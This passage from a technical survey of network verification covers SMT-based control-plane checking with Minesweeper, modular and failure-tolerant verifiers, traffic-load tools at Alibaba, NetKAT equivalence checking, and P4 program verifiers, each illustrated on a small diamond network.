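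The two border routers above have two stable solutions, since either can send its traffic through the other. A network can also have no stable solution. Suppose routers 1, 2 and 3 each have a direct link to a destination, but 1 prefers to go through 2, 2 through 3, and 3 through 1, provided that the next router is using its direct link. If 1 uses its direct link, 3 goes through 1. Router 2 then can't go through 3, so it uses its direct link, which makes 1 switch to going through 2. Assuming that 1 goes through 2 leads to a similar contradiction, so no choice of routes is stable and the routers would keep switching routes forever.

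A verifier has to consider all the routes together, because one announcement can displace another. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* (Beckett, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two routers and three outside neighbours, N1, N2 and N3. Router R1 connects to N1, and R2 connects to the other two. R1 ranks the neighbours N2, N1, N3, while R2 ranks them N3, N2, N1. If all three neighbours announce a route, R1 sends traffic to N1, because R2 chooses N3 and never passes on N2's route. A tool that follows only one or two paths may get this wrong. If it considers only the routes from N1 and N2, for example, it will conclude that R2 passes on N2's route and that R1 uses it instead of N1's.

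### Searching every environment with one formula

Minesweeper uses an SMT solver as in the first section, with link failures as variables alongside the packet and the outside announcements. If N is the formula for the network's stable states and P is the property the operator wants, the solver tries to satisfy

N ∧ ¬P.

Any solution is a counterexample.

Each possible route message becomes a record with fields such as prefix length, local preference and path cost, plus a bit called "valid" that is true if the message is present and covers the packet's destination. Filters become constraints between the records on either side of a link. Further constraints make each router pick its best valid record, and an access control list can block the packet even where a route exists.

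For the diamond, let dst be the packet's destination and e the record from B's outside neighbour. Assume that all links are up and that B prefers OSPF if both protocols offer the same prefix. For web traffic to the servers, the formula simplifies to:

```
leaves(B) = e.valid AND e.length > 24
reach(D)  = true
reach(C)  = reach(D)
reach(B)  = reach(D) AND NOT leaves(B)
reach(A)  = reach(B) OR reach(C)
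```

The property P is that A, B and C can all reach the servers. The counterexample from the first section now becomes dst = 10.2.0.5, e.valid = true and e.length = 25. The record doesn't need a separate field for the prefix, because 10.2.0.0/25 is the only 25-bit prefix that contains 10.2.0.5.

Whether the solver finds a violation depends on which routers P covers. Minesweeper's basic reachability test counts a router as connected if at least one of its next hops leads to the destination. If P covered only A, the solver would find no violation, because A still has a working path through C, even though every connection that A sends through B fails. An operator can detect the problem by including B in the property, as above, or by checking multipath consistency.

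Once B filters out such announcements, e.valid is false for every harmful record and the formula has no solution. *A proactive network analysis and bug-finding tool*, Batfish's guide to Minesweeper, has a very similar example. In a campus network with 13 routers, the solver finds that an outside neighbour can announce 2.128.0.0/25 and divert a border router's traffic. After the operator adds a filter, Minesweeper verifies that the property holds, even if any one link fails. It models failures by giving each link a variable that is 1 if the link is down and limiting the sum of these variables. The repaired diamond also survives any one failure, but any two failures cut at least one router off from D.

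If the solver finds no solution, either every stable state satisfies P or the network has no stable state for that destination. With the three routers that never settle, N has no solutions, so N ∧ ¬P has none either, whatever P is. Minesweeper would "verify" that the destination is reachable and also that it is unreachable. Solving N on its own would expose this case, but a solution shows only that the network settles in at least one environment. It might still fail to settle in others.

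The formula also leaves out the period before the network settles, when packets may loop or disappear. Because N describes a single packet, Minesweeper is hard to use for checking properties that connect two packets, such as a rule that one may reach a server only if another does.

### What Minesweeper found in 152 networks

Beckett and colleagues ran Minesweeper on 152 networks belonging to a large cloud provider. The networks had 2 to 25 routers each and had been running for years, so the obvious mistakes were probably gone. The researchers had no specifications from the operators, so they chose four properties that such networks should satisfy. They found 120 violations.

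In 67 cases, an outside neighbour could hijack a router's management address, which engineers use to log in. Beckett and colleagues consider these potentially serious for security, and each occurs only if the neighbour sends a particular announcement. Another 29 violations were differences between routers that should have behaved alike, usually because one access control list had an extra or missing entry. These may be copying mistakes. In the last 24, routers dropped packets deep inside the network instead of at its edge, and most of these only wasted capacity. The fourth property, that a single failure should not change which routers can reach each other, held everywhere.

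The first check took at most 60 milliseconds per network, and the slowest of the four took under 1.5 seconds. On artificial data centre networks with up to 405 routers, checking reachability took just under five minutes. These speeds depend on simplifying the formula before the solver starts. Removing the prefix field and treating addresses as whole numbers made verification more than 200 times faster. A test for 10.2.0.0/24 becomes 10.2.0.0 ≤ dst < 10.2.0.0 + 2⁸, and solvers handle such comparisons much better than long strings of bits. Merging duplicate records and removing fields that the network never uses made verification roughly 2.3 times faster again.

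### Compressing the network or dividing it

Large cloud networks have many thousands of routers, and a single formula for the whole network becomes too hard to solve. Bonsai, a 2018 tool by the Minesweeper researchers, uses symmetry to build a smaller network with equivalent routing behaviour. If B had no outside neighbour, B and C would play the same role for traffic to D, and Bonsai could merge them into one router, so a verifier would check a chain of three routers instead of the diamond. The outside neighbour breaks this symmetry because B may receive routes that C doesn't. Link failures also break it, because B can lose its link to D while C keeps its own.

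Another approach is to check each router separately. The operator writes an interface for each router that describes the routes it may hold. The verifier then checks that each router satisfies its own interface, assuming that its neighbours satisfy theirs. Each check is small, and many can run in parallel.

The obvious version of this method is unsound. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* demonstrates the problem on a small cloud network:

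```
outside n --[drop all routes]----> v <----> d --[internal only]--> e
inside  w --[mark as internal]---> v
```

Router w has a route with local preference 100. The link from w to v marks it as internal, so it passes through d and reaches e. Suppose the operator wrongly states that v and d both hold unmarked routes with preference 200, and that e holds no route. At v, the verifier compares w's route with the one that d supposedly holds. Preference 200 wins, so v satisfies its interface. At d, the only route comes from v, so d's interface also holds. The last link drops unmarked routes, so e's interface holds as well. The verifier wrongly concludes that e never receives w's route, because the false routes at v and d are the only evidence for each other.

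Three tools avoid such circular arguments in different ways:

- Kirigami requires each interface to give the exact route, which is hard to write and may need changing whenever the configuration changes.
- Lightyear, as its developers described it in 2022, allows looser interfaces but can only prove that a route never arrives somewhere. It suits rules about isolation, and cannot show that two places are connected.
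- Timepiece adds time to the interfaces. The verifier checks the starting state, and then checks that if all interfaces hold at time t, each router's interface holds at t + 1.

In the example, v and d have no route at time 0, so the false interfaces fail immediately. If the operator loosens them to allow "no route", they fail at time 1, when v receives the marked route from w and has no better route. In a correct set of interfaces, v has no route until time 1 and a marked route from then on, d has a marked route from time 2, and e has some route from time 3. These interfaces prove that e can reach w.

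Timepiece verified an artificial data centre network with 2,000 routers in 2.37 minutes on a machine with 96 cores. Checking a single Minesweeper-style formula timed out after two hours on a network of 80 routers. This isn't directly comparable with Minesweeper's five minutes for 405 routers, because Timepiece's evaluation used its own encoding and a different routing policy.

To get this speed, operators have to write the interfaces, although a failed check then points to a particular router. Timepiece also doesn't model packet filters, and it assumes that all routers update in step. *CB-VER*, the 2026 verifier, doesn't need that assumption because its proof covers delayed and reordered messages. Alan Tang (2023), one of Lightyear's developers, reports that a tool that proves network-wide BGP properties through local checks is in use and has found previously unknown bugs in real networks.

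Simulation is also hard to scale. Gupta (2022) reported that the largest demonstrations of control-plane verification covered two to three thousand routers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *S2* that large providers commonly have more than 10,000 switches or a billion routes, too many for a verifier on one server. Their tool, S2, extends Batfish to run on several servers, each of which simulates part of the network and checks part of the data plane. S2 also processes address prefixes in groups, so a server doesn't have to hold every route in memory at once. It verified networks with 10,000 routers and a billion routes within two hours. Operators don't need to write interfaces for S2, but like Batfish, it covers only the environments they choose to simulate.

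### Overlay networks

Many data centres run virtual networks, called overlays, on top of the physical one. A switch at the edge wraps each customer's packet inside another packet, and the physical network, or underlay, forwards it using only the outer header. A switch at the far end removes the wrapping. Two customers can then use the same addresses without their traffic mixing.

A verifier has to follow both headers. It also has to compute two sets of routes that depend on each other, because a switch can use an overlay route only if the underlay can reach the switch at the other end. Ordinary networks have a similar dependency, since two routers can exchange BGP routes only if their packets get through, and an access control list might block those packets. Batfish handles this by rechecking the connections between routers during the simulation, using the forwarding tables it has computed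 so far. It also supports EVPN and VXLAN, two standards that data centres use for overlays.

Overlays are harder for a formula like Minesweeper's, which describes one packet with one header. When a route's next hop needs its own lookup, Beckett and colleagues suggest adding a second copy of all the routing variables, and a packet wrapped in a second header would need something similar. MEV, a verifier from 2025, is designed for overlay networks. *Diagnosing and Repairing Distributed Routing Configurations Using Selective Symbolic Simulation* introduces S2Sim, which covers both the overlay and the network beneath it and also proposes repairs. S2Sim derives conditions that a correct configuration would satisfy, then uses symbolic simulation to find where the faulty one breaks them.

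## Verifying reachability and traffic load when links fail

Operators build spare links so that a network keeps working when some of its links fail. Verifying this by simulating the routing for every combination of failed links would take too long. A network of 1,000 links has about 167 million combinations of at most three failures, and checking one per second would take more than five years. Minesweeper represents each failure as a variable in its formula, but Abhashkumar, Gember-Jacobson and Akella (2020) note in *Tiramisu* that Minesweeper's solver may still have to try every combination in the worst case.

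### Counting cuts

Many questions about failures depend only on whether a path exists, not on which path the traffic takes. Gember-Jacobson, Viswanathan and colleagues (2016) used this observation to build a tool called ARC, described in *Fast Control Plane Analysis Using an Abstract Representation*. For each pair of source and destination subnets, ARC builds a graph whose nodes are routing processes, such as OSPF on router B. The graph contains exactly the paths that traffic could take under some combination of failures.

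A cut is a set of edges whose removal separates the source from the destination. If the smallest cut has c edges, traffic still gets through after any c − 1 failures, but some set of c failures stops it. By Menger's theorem, c is also the largest number of paths from source to destination that share no edge. In the diamond network, two separate paths join A to D, so c = 2 and the network tolerates any single failure. Standard algorithms find the smallest cut without listing combinations of failures, so the check takes the same time however many failures the operator wants to tolerate.

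ARC can also prove that two subnets stay isolated when links fail. This check is needed because a failure can open a path between them. In an example from Gember-Jacobson and colleagues, filters on two routers stop subnet S from reaching subnet T. The company then buys a start-up and connects the start-up's network to its own. If two particular links fail, traffic from S reaches T through the start-up's network, bypassing both filters.

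Gember-Jacobson and colleagues tested ARC on 314 data centre networks, the largest of which had a few tens of routers. Reading the configurations and building the graphs took at most 11.8 seconds per network. Checking reachability under failures for all pairs of subnets then took under a second in 99% of the networks and 1.13 seconds in the slowest. The version of Batfish available at the time took 48 to 131 seconds for each failure scenario. ARC found no errors in these networks, which they attribute to the operator's use of other verification tools.

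ARC's count can be wrong if two edges of the graph depend on the same cable. Abhashkumar and colleagues describe a router with two cables, one of which carries both an OSPF and a BGP connection. Cutting both cables isolates the router, but ARC's graph has three edges into it, so ARC calculates that the router can lose any two links and stay connected.

The tool Tiramisu has one failure variable for each physical link, as Minesweeper does. It finds the fewest link failures that stop the traffic by solving an integer program, an optimisation problem over whole numbers. Tiramisu also handles iBGP, the form of BGP used between routers in the same network, and the tags that operators attach to routes to control where those routes spread.

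Routers ignore filters when choosing routes, so a single failure can stop traffic even when an unfiltered path remains. Suppose three separate paths join two subnets, and a filter on the second-best path drops their traffic. If the best path fails, the routers switch to the second and the filter drops every packet, although the third path still works. Tiramisu computes the fewest failures that disconnect the subnets and the fewest that push traffic into a filter, and takes the smaller number as the number of failures needed to stop traffic.

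On networks with up to 158 routers, Tiramisu took less than 0.12 seconds for each pair of subnets. A large network can have more than 100,000 such pairs, so a full check could take hours on one processor. Like Batfish, Tiramisu covers only the outside announcements that an engineer supplies.

### Skipping equivalent failures

Plankton checks combinations of failures one at a time but skips most of them. It uses a model checker, a program that runs a system step by step and explores every branch when more than one thing could happen next. Plankton removes the failed links and then runs a simplified routing protocol on the rest of the network. In a test reported in *Plankton*, running a shortest-path algorithm this way on a 180-node network was about 12,000 times faster than giving the same problem to an SMT solver, which leaves time to explore many branches.

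Plankton reduces the number of branches in several ways:

- It fails only one link from each group of equivalent links. In the diamond without the outside neighbour, failing A-B has the same effect as failing A-C, and failing B-D the same effect as failing C-D, so two single failures stand for all four.
- If the order in which routers update can't affect the result, it tries only one order.
- It abandons a run as soon as a router has to replace a route it has already chosen. This is safe because the researchers proved that for every stable state, some run leads there without any such replacement.
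- It stops once the routers that matter for the property have chosen their routes.

Plankton branches on message timing where timing matters, so it can find violations that occur in only one of several stable states. It verified networks of more than 300 devices in under a second, whereas Minesweeper did not finish a loop check on 245 devices within four hours.

The speed depends on the protocols, however. When Abhashkumar and colleagues tested both tools with one link failure, Tiramisu was 100 to 300 times faster than Plankton on small iBGP networks, and Plankton ran out of memory on large ones. On networks that ran only OSPF, Tiramisu was 2 to 50 times faster, except on one network where Plankton may have happened to try a harmful failure early.

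*Symbolic Router Execution* (Zhang, Wang and Gember-Jacobson, 2022) instead encodes packet headers and failures together in binary decision diagrams. More recent work tries to show engineers which parts of a configuration they can safely edit, which a verdict of "pass" doesn't do. Lin, Zhang and Chen (2026) derive a condition for each place in a configuration. Any replacement value that meets the condition preserves the property under every failure the operator has allowed for.

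### From reachability to load

All these tools would correctly report that reachability in the diamond survives any single link failure. But any such failure puts 12 Gbit/s on 10 Gbit/s links, as raising the cost of A-B did, so users lose traffic.

Adding links does not necessarily solve this. *How (Not) to Shoot in Your Foot with SDN Local Fast Failover* (2013) considers a network in which every router links directly to every other and all send traffic to one destination. Each router reacts to failures using only local rules installed in advance. The paper proves that if such rules keep everything connected through φ failures, some set of failures puts a load of at least √φ on one link, even when many other paths remain.

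To check load, a verifier needs to know how much traffic enters the network, where it is going and how routers split it between paths. It must also add up the traffic of all users, whereas a reachability check can take each pair of subnets separately. Subramanian, Abhashkumar and colleagues (2020) extended ARC to check load in *Detecting Network Load Violations for Distributed Control Planes*. Their tool, QARC, assigns weights to the edges of ARC's graphs such that, after any failure, traffic follows the shortest remaining path. It then uses an integer program to search for a set of k failures that overloads a link. For the diamond with k = 1, failing A-B would put 12 Gbit/s on A-C. QARC can also calculate the smallest upgrade that prevents overload, which here is 2 Gbit/s of extra capacity on each of the four links.

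The traffic can be variable too. An operator might allow each flow to grow by up to 50% and the total by up to 10%. No program could list all the possible traffic levels, because there are infinitely many. With fixed traffic, the researchers compared QARC with checking every failure separately on a network of more than 100 links, estimating the total time for separate checks from the time for one:

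| Failed links | Checking each scenario | QARC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 seconds | 9.6 seconds |
| 2 | 17 minutes | 22 seconds |
| 3 | 14.8 hours | 81 seconds |
| 4 | 584 hours | 0.4 hours |

QARC found that a single failure could overload a link in 139 of 200 data centre and internet provider networks. This figure depends heavily on the test conditions. Subramanian and colleagues didn't have the networks' actual traffic, so they used sampled or artificial traffic and scaled it until the busiest link was 65% to 80% full before any failure. Slightly fewer networks had overloads with two failures than with one, because two failures disconnect more users, which removes their traffic. An operator who wants to cover up to two failures therefore has to check single failures and double failures separately.

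### Load on Alibaba's network

QARC assumes that traffic follows shortest paths, so it does not support BGP local preference or several other common features, including segment routing. In segment routing, a router writes a list of intermediate stops into a packet's header. Alibaba Cloud relies on this method in the wide-area network that joins its data centres, so its engineers built their own tools.

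*Reasoning about Network Traffic Load Property at Production Scale* (Li, Ye et al., 2024) reports that more than 90% of the outages caused by misconfigurations on Alibaba's network over three years involved traffic load. The share is so high partly because Hoyan, Alibaba's reachability verifier, had already prevented most misconfigurations of other kinds.

The tool Jingubang simulates the load on every link for a failure or configuration change that an engineer specifies. It uses the configurations, external routes and minute-by-minute traffic records to calculate how each router divides each flow. Simulating an hour of traffic on the whole network took four to five minutes. For a new failure, Jingubang recalculates only the flows that change. This took 4.3 seconds on average in a part of the network that carries 85% of the traffic.

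In one case, engineers planned to turn off a routing protocol on a set of links, one router at a time. Jingubang predicted that after the first step, traffic would move to backup links with a tenth of the usual capacity and load them to as much as 150%.

The researchers also compared Jingubang's predictions with measured loads during real failures. Accuracy across the whole network, averaged over links and weighted by traffic, was between 88% and 92%. The errors arose mostly because Alibaba's monitoring missed some outside routes. With errors of this size, a link that Jingubang predicts will be 95% full could be overloaded.

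Jingubang would have to simulate every combination of failures separately to cover them all. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A General and Efficient Approach to Verifying Traffic Load Properties*, present YU, which computes the load on each link as a function of which links are up. For the diamond, one such function is:

```
load on A-C =   0 Gbit/s  if A-C or C-D is down
               12 Gbit/s  if both are up, but A-B or B-D is down
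                6 Gbit/s  if all four links are up
```

YU stores each function as a binary decision diagram whose end points are numbers instead of "yes" and "no". It then only has to look for an end point above 10. If the operator wants to cover at most k failures, YU simplifies the diagram by ignoring differences that appear only with more than k failures. It also combines flows that send the same share of their traffic over a link in every scenario.

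Alibaba's network has about 1,000 routers and 4,000 links, so there are just over 8 million scenarios with at most two link failures. YU checked them all for overloaded links in 28.6 minutes, using an hour of traffic with about two billion flows. On a part of the network with only 200 links, Jingubang took 95.7 minutes to check two failures, 448 times as long as YU. YU needs the routes to be computed first, and the researchers left out cases where this took more than 12 hours, so the whole-network tests stopped at two failures.

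YU has found real faults during its daily use. One router had a rule to discard traffic for 10.0.0.0/8 and a working route to the smaller range 10.1.0.0/26. It advertised only the larger range to a neighbour. While the router had the route to the smaller range, it forwarded the neighbour's traffic for that range correctly, because routers use the longest matching prefix. If the router lost its link to the wide-area network, it would lose that route and discard the traffic, although other paths still worked.

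Load can also shift without any link failing. For example, if an outside network withdraws a BGP route, traffic may leave through a different router and use different links. *Verifying maximum link loads in a changing world* (Schneider, Vissicchio and Vanbever, 2025) presented Velo, which finds the maximum load on links under both failures and BGP route changes.

### How likely is a failure?

A guarantee for up to k failures treats every combination of failures alike, however unlikely. In *Probabilistic Verification of Network Configurations*, Steffen, Gehr and colleagues (2020) argue that the fraction of time a property holds is often what matters. Their tool, NetDice, estimates this fraction from the configurations and the probabilities of failure.

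Suppose each link in the diamond is down with probability 0.001, independently of the others. The path through B works if both its links are up, which has probability 0.999² = 0.998001. It is therefore down with probability 0.001999, and so is the path through C. The probability that both are down is

0.001999² ≈ 0.000004,

or about 4 in a million, which amounts to roughly two minutes a year.

NetDice can get such results without checking every scenario, because it identifies links whose failure provably cannot affect the property. For instance, while A-B and B-D are up, A can reach D whether or not the other two links fail. This covers four of the 16 scenarios at once, which have a combined probability of 99.8%. NetDice takes a few minutes on large networks, although Steffen (2020), in *NetDice verifies your SLAs using probabilistic analysis*, says it supports a limited range of protocols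 and configurations. *Probabilistic Analysis of Network Availability* presents a tool that is up to 2.25 times faster than earlier ones. Researchers have also calculated delivery probabilities with probabilistic NetKAT, a language for describing networks.

A reachability figure does not account for time when the network is connected but overloaded. Exactly one of the diamond's two paths is down with probability 2 × 0.001999 × 0.998001, or about 0.4%. If users always send 12 Gbit/s, the network is overloaded for about 35 hours a year, about a thousand times as long as it is disconnected.

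All these figures assume that links fail independently. Suppose the fibres for A-B and A-C leave the building through the same duct, and that, in addition to the separate failures, there is a 0.0001 probability at any given time that an excavator or a fire has cut both. The shared duct raises each link's probability of failure by only a tenth, but it makes disconnection about 26 times as likely, raising its probability from 4 to about 104 in a million, or from two minutes a year to 55. The size of the smallest cut is also misleading, because it is still two links even though one accident can remove both.

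NetDice can include correlated failures, and a verifier like Tiramisu could in principle represent a shared duct with a single variable, as it does a shared cable. Both approaches require information about the duct, but router configurations don't normally record where fibres run. The probability of a rare accident is also hard to estimate from a few years of records.

### Before the network settles

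Like Minesweeper, these tools leave out the period before the routers settle on new routes. If B-D fails, B may update its table first and start sending packets for the servers back to A. Until A updates its own table, it still sends half of its connections to B, and their packets loop between the two routers. According to *Plankton*, no configuration verifier of its time could check for such temporary loops. The tools also don't calculate how long the routers take to settle, so the two minutes a year in the example don't include the short interruption after each failure.

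Load checks are also difficult because traffic responds to the network. Many applications slow down when they lose packets, so users who were sending 12 Gbit/s may soon send less. A failure can also change the routes that a network announces to others, which changes where outside traffic enters. Jingubang adjusts for this using rules of thumb from Alibaba's operators. It uses per-minute traffic totals, so it can miss a burst that overloads a link for less than a second.

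## Network programming languages and programmable switches

Most of the tools described so far need a separate algorithm for each kind of property. With NetKAT, a small language that appeared in 2014, an engineer writes the network as a program and checks any property by testing whether two programs are equivalent, which a computer can always decide. NetKAT describes only the data plane, so, like header space analysis, it starts from existing forwarding tables.

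### NetKAT

A NetKAT program takes one packet and returns a set of packets. A packet is a list of fields with values, and one of the fields, sw, holds the packet's current location. Moeller, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *KATch*, build programs from these parts:

- ⊥ drops the packet and ⊤ passes it on unchanged.
- The test f=v passes the packet on if field f has the value v, and drops it otherwise. The test f≠v does the opposite.
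- The assignment f←v sets field f to v.
- The union p + q gives a copy of the packet to p and another to q, and collects the results.
- The sequence p · q runs q on whatever p returns.
- The iteration p* runs p any number of times, including zero, and collects all the results.

Union, sequence and iteration are the operations of regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, and they obey the laws of Kleene algebra. Tests obey the laws of Boolean logic. In the 1990s, Dexter Kozen combined the two sets of laws in Kleene algebra with tests, which *Kleene Algebra Modulo Theories* (2017) describes as a language with loops and decisions. The tests and actions in Kozen's algebra are symbols with no particular meaning. NetKAT adds packet fields and laws about them. For example, f←v · f=v ≡ f←v holds because testing a field for a value always succeeds just after assigning it that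 value.

In the diamond network, let S stand for the servers, let the field "next" hold the next hop, and let dst=servers be short for the 24 one-bit tests that pick out 10.2.0.0/24. The forwarding rules p and the links t are then:

```
p =   sw=A · dst=servers · (next←B + next←C)
    + sw=B · dst=servers · next←D
    + sw=C · dst=servers · next←D
    + sw=D · dst=servers · dstport=443 · next←S

t =   sw=A · (next=B · sw←B + next=C · sw←C)
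    + sw=B · next=D · sw←D
    + sw=C · next=D · sw←D
    + sw=D · next=S · sw←S
```

One hop is p · t, and (p · t)* covers any number of hops. If "in" is a test for packets at the start and "out" is a test for packets at the destination, the reachability question is whether

in · (p · t)* · out ≡ ⊥.

If the two sides are equivalent, no packet gets through. When in is sw=A and out is sw=S, they are not equivalent, because a web packet reaches the servers in three hops. Changing in to sw=A · dstport≠443 makes them equivalent. No rule changes dstport, so dstport≠443 still holds for any packet that reaches D, where the filter tests dstport=443. The two tests in sequence equal ⊥, and any sequence that contains ⊥ is itself ⊥. This proves that the filter stops everything except web traffic.

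The first result is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that some packet arrives. To show that every web packet does, the engineer can compare the network with a program that moves such packets straight to the servers:

```
sw=A · dst=servers · dstport=443 · (p · t)* · sw=S
    ≡  sw=A · dst=servers · dstport=443 · next←S · sw←S
```

This equation holds, but it also holds after the outside neighbour announces 10.2.0.0/25 and B starts sending packets for half of the server addresses out of the network. The union at A makes two copies of each packet, and the copy that goes through C still arrives. To catch the fault, the engineer has to check something else, such as whether any packet for the servers can reach the outside neighbour.

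These equations compare only the packets that go in and come out. If the path matters, the engineer adds the instruction dup, which records the packet's current state, after each hop. Two programs are then equivalent only if they send packets along the same paths. Moeller and colleagues use this to check isolation. If net₁ and net₂ each describe one hop in a slice, including dup, the slices are separate if

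net₁* + net₂* ≡ (net₁ + net₂)*.

The right side lets a packet mix hops from both slices, so the equation fails if any packet can cross from one slice to the other.

Engineers can also use NetKAT to program a network. *Network Verification* (Foster, 2022) gives an example with two switches joined by one link. Packets that enter the first switch on port 1 must leave the second on port 5, and packets that enter on port 2 must leave on port 6. The second switch can't tell the two groups apart, so the first must mark them with a tag. An engineer who writes each switch's rules separately has to invent the tags. With NetKAT, the engineer can describe the two complete paths, and the compiler adds the tags and produces rules for each switch.

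### Deciding whether two programs are equivalent

Foster states that NetKAT's short list of axioms is sound and complete. Soundness means that if p ≡ q can be derived from the axioms, then programs p and q return the same result for every packet. Completeness is the converse. Equivalence is also decidable, meaning that an algorithm can check whether any two NetKAT programs are equivalent and always finish with the right answer. No such algorithm exists for general-purpose programming languages. NetKAT has one because its tests and assignments use only constants, so a program can produce only finitely many different packets.

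Deciding equivalence may still take a long time. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable using memory polynomial in the size of the input. Known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

The usual algorithm turns each program into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states, and runs the two automata side by side to look for a packet on which they differ. Checking one packet at a time would be impractical, so KATch, a tool by Moeller and colleagues, handles large sets of packets at once. It uses diagrams similar to binary decision diagrams that also record how a program changes each field. If two programs differ, KATch computes the exact set of input packets that cause the difference.

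Moeller and colleagues tested KATch on 261 real network layouts with artificial shortest-path routing. On the largest, which has 754 nodes, KATch took 9.87 seconds and less than 1 GB of memory to check whether one node could reach another, and 19.44 seconds to check all pairs. Frenetic, the previous NetKAT verifier, ran out of memory at 200 GB. On a smaller network, KATch took half a second to run a query that took Frenetic more than five hours.

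APKeep was faster than KATch on small networks but took 111 seconds to check all pairs in the largest one. Moeller and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the test didn't use APKeep's support for prefix matching, address translation and rapid updates. The result still suggests that a general method can match the speed of specialised ones on simple forwarding tables.

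### Probabilities

Ordinary NetKAT can express whether a packet can arrive. Probabilistic NetKAT adds random choice, so it can also express how likely the packet is to arrive. In the diamond, a random choice with probability ½ for each path would replace the union at A. After the harmful announcement, the probability that a web packet for 10.2.0.5 arrives falls from 1 to ½, which reveals the fault that the equation missed.

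Iteration is much harder to compute with probabilities. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast Quantitative Analyzer for NetKAT*, illustrate this with a switch that retries transmissions. In each time slot, it sends a ready packet with probability ¼, puts it on hold with probability ½ and drops it otherwise. A waiting packet keeps waiting with probability ½, becomes ready again with probability ¼ and gets dropped otherwise. If r and w are the probabilities of eventual delivery from the two states, then

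r = ¼ + ½w and w = ½w + ¼r.

The second equation gives w = ½r, and substituting this into the first gives r = ⅓ and w = ⅙.

KATch has to solve the loop algebraically to find these values, because repeating it would never reach them exactly. In ordinary NetKAT, the set of results stops growing after finitely many rounds, and KATch stops there. With probabilities, the total for a ready packet grows from ¼ to 5/16 to 21/64 as KATch allows for more retries, and approaches ⅓ without reaching it.

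An earlier tool, McNetKAT, does this by turning the program into a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Smolka, Kumar and colleagues report in *Scalable Verification of Probabilistic Networks* (2019) that it gives exact answers for networks with thousands of nodes. The tradeoff is that it does not support the language's dup operator, and programs must use conditionals and loops instead of unrestricted union and iteration.

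The tool by Lu and colleagues is orders of magnitude faster than McNetKAT and about as fast as KATch on yes-or-no questions. It can also compute quantities other than probabilities. For example, if sequence adds delays and union keeps the smallest, the result is the shortest delay between two points. The researchers formalised the method in 53,000 lines of Lean, writing some of the proofs with the AI coding tools Codex and Claude Code and checking them by hand.

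A similar calculation with link capacities gives the capacity of the widest path, which is 10 Gbit/s in the diamond. The calculation doesn't add up the traffic of different users, so it wouldn't detect the overload when all 12 Gbit/s goes through C.

### P4 programs and their tables

NetKAT describes what a switch does with packets but not how its chip does it. The chip's manufacturer fixes the sequence of processing steps in most switches, but the operator of a programmable switch writes that sequence, usually in a language called P4. A P4 program specifies which headers the switch recognises, which tables a packet passes through, which fields each table matches, which actions it can take and how the switch reassembles the packet at the end.

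A P4 program does not contain the table entries. The Open Networking Foundation's *P4₁₆ Language Specification* (2020) restricts P4 to the data plane, and separate control software adds the entries while the switch runs. A P4 program for B would declare a table that matches destination addresses and can forward or drop packets. The entry that sends 10.2.0.0/24 to D would come from the control software, so the program alone doesn't determine where B sends packets.

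A verifier can check a snapshot of a switch's table entries, but its result may no longer hold after the next change. If it instead allows for every possible entry, it raises false alarms. For example, suppose an action reads a packet's IPv4 address. Some possible entry would apply that action to a packet with no IPv4 header, so the verifier would report a read of an undefined value, even though a sensible controller would never install that entry.

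The tool p4v lets engineers rule out such cases. *Verifiable Networks* (Foster, 2020) describes how an engineer adds assertions, which the program must satisfy, and assumptions, which the packets and table entries must satisfy. An engineer can assume, for example, that a table takes its IPv4 action exactly when the packet has an IPv4 header. Like Minesweeper, p4v then uses a solver to search for a counterexample. For p4v, this is a packet that violates an assertion without breaking any assumption, together with the packet's path through the program.

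Foster's main test was switch.p4, an open-source program with 5,599 lines and 120 tables. A programmer took about two days to write 758 lines of assumptions. The tool found ten bugs: two in the parser, four in actions, one invalid table read and three that Foster labels "infeasible control-plane", which probably means the program would work only with table entries that no controller could supply.

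A proof from p4v holds only while the controller satisfies the proof's assumptions about it. *When P4 isn't Enough* (Campbell, 2025) covers ways to infer such assumptions from the program, so engineers would not have to write them all by hand.

Vera, another verifier, uses symbolic execution. It treats the values in the packet's fields as unknowns, follows the paths through the program and collects the conditions for taking each one. Stoenescu, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2018), in *Debugging P4 programs with vera*, report that it automatically finds invalid memory accesses, loops, tunnelling errors, and errors in reading and reassembling headers.

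### Aquila at Alibaba

Alibaba's engineers found that neither tool could handle their programs. A single switch at the edge of Alibaba's network might combine a firewall, a load balancer and other functions in thousands of lines of P4. *Aquila* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2021) traces part of the problem to parsers. Several routes through a parser can lead to the same state, and earlier tools copied that state once for each route, which expanded one parser from 30 states to 1,174. Aquila keeps the original 30 by ordering the states and giving each a variable that records whether the packet has reached it.

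The table shows how long each tool took to find every place where a program might read a missing header. Tian and colleagues tested their own reimplementation of p4v, set limits of 32 GB of memory and two hours, and made no assumptions about the entries in the program's tables.

| Program | Aquila | p4v | Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetCache, 538 lines | 9.6 s | 16.1 s | 241 s |
| switch.p4, 5,599 lines | 347 s | Out of memory | Over two hours |
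| An Alibaba program, more than 6,000 lines | 733 s | Out of memory | Unsupported version of P4 |

Aquila can check either a snapshot of the table entries or all possible entries. With the second option, engineers can blocklist bug-triggering entries before any controller tries to install them.

Aquila took 40 seconds to find a bug in a rule for choosing between two tables. Packets with an IPv6 header went to the IPv6 table. All others went to the IPv4 table if they had an IPv4 header or if a certain setting was off. With the setting off, a packet with neither header would reach the IPv4 table, and the switch would try to read an address the packet didn't have.

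Another bug came from a planned update. An access control list accepted packets for 10.0.1.0/24 and dropped packets for 20.0.1.0/24, and a later table rewrote addresses in the first range to addresses in the second. The update moved the rewrite ahead of the list, so the list would have dropped all traffic for 10.0.1.0/24, even though each part was correct on its own.

Aquila also found a copy-and-paste error and a program that reassembled headers in the wrong order. Tian and colleagues report no service failures from data-plane bugs in Aquila's first half year of use. About 90% of Alibaba's specifications are for particular services, such as a rule about which packets must keep a priority marking. Tools that look only for generic errors, such as missing headers, can't check these specifications.

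Tian and colleagues found tens of errors in the Aquila verifier itself by comparing its translation of each program with one from a separate tool. They found most of them early in development. One error made Aquila's model of a parser accept more packets than the real parser would.

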